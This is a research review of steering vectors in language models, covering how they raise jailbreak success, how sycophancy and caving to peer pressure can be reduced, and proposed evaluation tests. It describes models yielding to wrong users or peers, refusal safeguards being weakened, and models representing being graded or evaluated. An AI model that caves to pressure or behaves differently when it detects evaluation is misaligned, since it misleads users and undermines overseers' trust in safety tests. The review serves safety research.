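A steering vector can weaken a safeguard unrelated to the behaviour it targets. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built mean-difference vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some vectors raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points.

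The effect depended mostly on how much a vector pointed against the model's refusal direction. The more it did, the more often jailbreaks succeeded. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in success rate between vectors in five of the six models, but the smallest model showed no such relation. Scores on general-knowledge tests mostly changed by less than 5 points, so a developer who checked only those could easily miss the problem.

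Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, and steering away from it had roughly the opposite effect, which is reassuring. However, a vector that strengthens refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues observed this with a vector for another behaviour, so it is only a plausible side effect of steering against sycophancy.

Subtracting a steering vector doesn't always reverse the effect of adding it. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. In Llama 3.1 8B, both adding and subtracting these vectors made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

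The side effect can also be larger than the intended effect. When Li and Kasneci added a sycophancy vector to Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreak success rose by an average of 10.6 points across seven attack scenarios, while the sycophancy score changed by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose a fuller test of specificity. It asks whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether that related behaviour survives under attack. They applied it to steering against over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that only sound dangerous. To protect genuine refusals, they included examples of them when they built the vectors. These are the results for mean-difference steering, with rates before and after:

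| Model | Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The first two columns suggest that steering succeeded with modest drawbacks, but the last shows a serious loss of safety under jailbreaks. Four other steering methods had the same problem, and across all five methods and four models, safety under jailbreaks always fell, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed the evaluations in 12 earlier steering papers and found that two had checked related behaviour, but none had done so under attack.

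A vector against caving may well do less damage than one against over-refusal, because over-refusal is so close to refusal. But the damage can't be inferred from a vector's name, so it has to be measured for each vector.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Some of this damage can be repaired. Li and colleagues first deleted the part of each vector that lay along the standard refusal direction, which typically reduced the effect on jailbreaks by only 15–25%. Li and Kasneci instead searched for a better direction to delete. If r is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

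v* = v − (r·v) r

rescaled to the original length of v. They adjusted r by gradient descent to restore refusals of harmful requests, subject to two conditions. The steered outputs had to stay close to those of the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests had to stay close to the unsteered level. The table gives the average success rate of jailbreaks over three behaviours and seven attack scenarios:

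| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search, and the vectors kept most or all of their intended effect. In Llama, the worst case fell from 51.2% to 8.3%, still above the unsteered worst case of 4.7%. Each correction took 90 to 120 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, so it makes steering less convenient without making it expensive.

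These results weaken the argument that steering always makes a model less safe. In principle, a similar search could also require the model to keep accepting valid corrections, but this can work only if caving and correction depend on separable parts of the vector. Lee's simpler attempts to separate the two failed, though a direct search might succeed.

### What prompting can and cannot replace

Prompts are the obvious alternative to steering, since they cost even less and need no access to the model's activations. Hussain and Nielbo compared five prompts against group pressure with a sixth that asks the model to reason through the question before it answers. On MMLU, resistance (keeping a right answer against wrong peers) and receptivity (adopting a right answer from peers) changed as follows:

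| Method | Resistance (points) | Receptivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first five methods and the case with no added prompt lie close to a downward-sloping line. A straight line explains 80–90% of the variation in resistance between these six points on each of the three tests. On MMLU, the line also slopes downward in 22 of the 23 models when each is plotted separately, so the pattern isn't an artefact of averaging.

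Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to escape this trade-off. It instructs the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name. The instruction still reduced receptivity by about twice as much as it increased resistance. They argue that the model cannot distinguish a confident peer who is wrong from one who is right, so an instruction can only raise or lower its trust in all peers.

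A fixed vector has the same limitation because it contains no information about which peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo didn't test steering, but Lee's results on caving and correction under a user's challenge fit this explanation.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the peers are. Let w be the share of cases where the model is right and its peers are unanimously wrong, and u the share where the model is wrong and its peers are unanimously right. Reflection increases the number of right answers only if 7.9w > 15.3u, so w must be almost twice u. For Question Distillation, w must be only about 1.1 times u. Reflection would make the final answers worse in a system whose agents usually correct one another.

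Having the model reason first was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity, and only where the model could work out the answer. In 20 MMLU subjects, mainly mathematics and physical sciences, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, neither changed clearly. On SimpleQA and on graduate-level science questions that the models usually got wrong, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity by 7 to 10 points, much as the other prompts did.

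The gain in receptivity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo also divided the subjects into groups after noticing the pattern, but a rater who didn't know about the study assigned 56 of the 57 subjects to the same groups, which makes a biased division unlikely.

Reasoning helps because it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the peers. Looking up the answer or running a calculation should help for the same reason, even on questions of recall, though Hussain and Nielbo have not tested this. A larger model may not help, since conformity across the 23 models fell as accuracy rose but had no relation to the number of active parameters.

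### A dissenting peer

Changing the group can reduce a model's yielding to group pressure more than steering does. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, one peer who argued for the right answer reduced yielding by 54 to 73 points, far more than any steering result on group pressure. The reduction was in this range whether the peer's arguments appeared in user messages, assistant messages or tool output.

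Hussain and Nielbo found a much smaller benefit, with one correct dissenter reducing conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 points on SimpleQA. The low starting rate limits the possible reduction on MMLU but not on SimpleQA. Kumarappan and Mujoo used one model and only questions that it answered confidently when alone, while Hussain and Nielbo included every question a model had answered correctly, some of them by luck. A dissenter may help most on questions the model already answers confidently alone.

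The dissenter also has to give the right answer. The Devil's Advocate prompt breaks the group's unanimity by adding a second wrong answer to the discussion, but the small increase in resistance was not clearly different from zero.

A designer can't guarantee a correct dissenter without knowing the answer, which limits the remedy in practice. The designer can have an extra agent answer before it sees the others' answers, but an agent that is right on 80% of questions overall will probably be right less often on those that mislead the rest of the group. The remedy also doesn't apply when the pressure comes from a single user.

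### Steering compared with training

Training changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model to respond differently to different inputs. A single added vector can produce different responses only through the thresholds already in the network. Pandey's training used examples of users who were wrong and users who were right, and it removed nearly all of the sycophancy in Mistral 7B, a larger proportional reduction than most steering trials achieved.

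Training needs examples and computing power, and a developer can't adjust it from one request to the next. Ordinary post-training has also left much of the problem in place. The Llama model that yielded almost every time to peers in tool output was a fully trained chat model.

Steering can also repair damage that training causes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* trained models on data that made them more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. In one case, training on mistaken answers to mathematics questions produced all three traits. Steering against a trait's vector after training was effective at reversing the change. This case favours the method because the developer knows that recent training caused the behaviour and can compare the model before and after it.

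A developer can also apply the vector during training, to stop the trait from developing. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares this with steering after training in Qwen2.5 7B. It scores each model on hallucination, on whether it learned the new facts in its training data, and on MMLU. All three scores matter because a method could prevent hallucination simply by preventing the model from learning.

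### How developers have used steering

Anthropic considered steering for a commercial product in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The original system card described a hidden safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier language models. The safeguard would make the model less effective at such work through methods such as modified prompts, steering vectors or a light form of fine-tuning, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

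Critics objected that users would receive worse answers without knowing it, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that detect these requests. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model then answers and the user sees a notice. The card confirms that the safeguard's first version modified the model's capabilities as it ran and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

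Steering vectors were one of three methods on the list, so this episode doesn't show that the launched safeguard used them. It also provides little evidence about whether steering can help a model resist social pressure. The purpose was to make the model worse at a task, which almost any sufficiently strong disturbance can do. Getting a model to keep a correct answer when a user objects is harder, because the model still has to produce that answer.

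Steering has a clearer role in testing. In experiments described in the same system card, Anthropic steered Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted partners, against "grader awareness", its internal representation of being graded. This changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Researchers also inhibited its representations of being evaluated to check how far they could trust their other safety tests. If such an intervention fails, the test becomes less informative, but users don't depend on the intervention for protection.

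### The case for steering and the case against relying on it

A mean-difference vector takes little compute to make, and a developer can switch it off at once. A developer who finds that a released model is sycophantic could apply one the same day while preparing a better fix. Steering is also valuable for research because researchers can use it to test predictions about what a vector does. The prediction for Pandey's supposed sycophancy direction turned out to be wrong.

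Steering fits some applications better than others. If a model marks exam papers and students can object but can't submit new evidence, a vector that blocks most changes to its marks does little harm. Users of a medical or coding assistant often have information that the model lacks, so the same vector could do real harm there.

Even a weak steering vector can help as one of several safeguards. Suppose a model caves on 10% of challenges, steering prevents half of these failures and another measure prevents 80%. If the two work independently, the model still caves on 1% of challenges. If steering also misses every failure that the other measure misses, the rate is 2% and steering adds nothing. Such overlap is likely, because models tend to cave on answers they are unsure of, whichever measure is used.

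The main argument against relying on steering alone is that it can reduce valid corrections and agreement with users who are right. The trials that measured this loss usually found it, but the trials with the largest reductions in sycophancy didn't measure it. A model may also drift away from the steered behaviour during a long reply.

Anyone who controls the software that runs the model can also remove the vector, and a new version of the model may need a new vector. Remedies that add evidence, such as having the model reason about a question it can solve or including a correct dissenter, do better on both kinds of error or reduce conformity more. The evidence therefore supports steering as a temporary or additional measure, with monitoring, but not as the only protection against caving.

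### Minimum tests for a claim of removal

A developer who claims that steering has removed a social-pressure behaviour should fix the vector, layer and strength in advance, set a pass mark for each measure, and then run at least these tests:

1. **New questions and new pressure.** Hold out whole questions, and at least one kind of challenge and one message role that played no part in building the vector. If a probe helped to choose the vector, it should also pass a shuffled-label check.
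2. **Controls.** Compare the vector with no steering, with several random vectors of equal length and with a short system prompt. If the prompt does as well, there is little reason to steer.
3. **Individual outcomes.** For each question, record whether steering prevented a failure, caused one or changed nothing.
4. **Wanted behaviour.** Report the correction rate beside the cave rate, and test agreement with both a claim and its opposite, as Buchan did. For group pressure, include peers who are right.
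5. **Realistic replies.** Let the model reason and answer in its own words over several turns, and check that the text is coherent and reaches the right answer.
6. **Other safeguards.** Measure refusals of harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests.
7. **An upper limit.** Give the 95% limit on the failure rate per challenge and per conversation, based on the number of independent questions.

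The fourth test needs more data than most trials have had. Suppose the unsteered and steered models each give wrong first answers to a separate set of 300 questions, and each then corrects about 14% of those answers. The margin of error on the difference is about 5.6 points, so the test could miss a one-third drop in corrections. Using the same questions for both models narrows the margin, but a convincing result may still require well over a thousand wrong first answers.

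The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model or its prompt changes, since a small change to the prompt altered both the benefit and the harm of steering in Buchan's trial.
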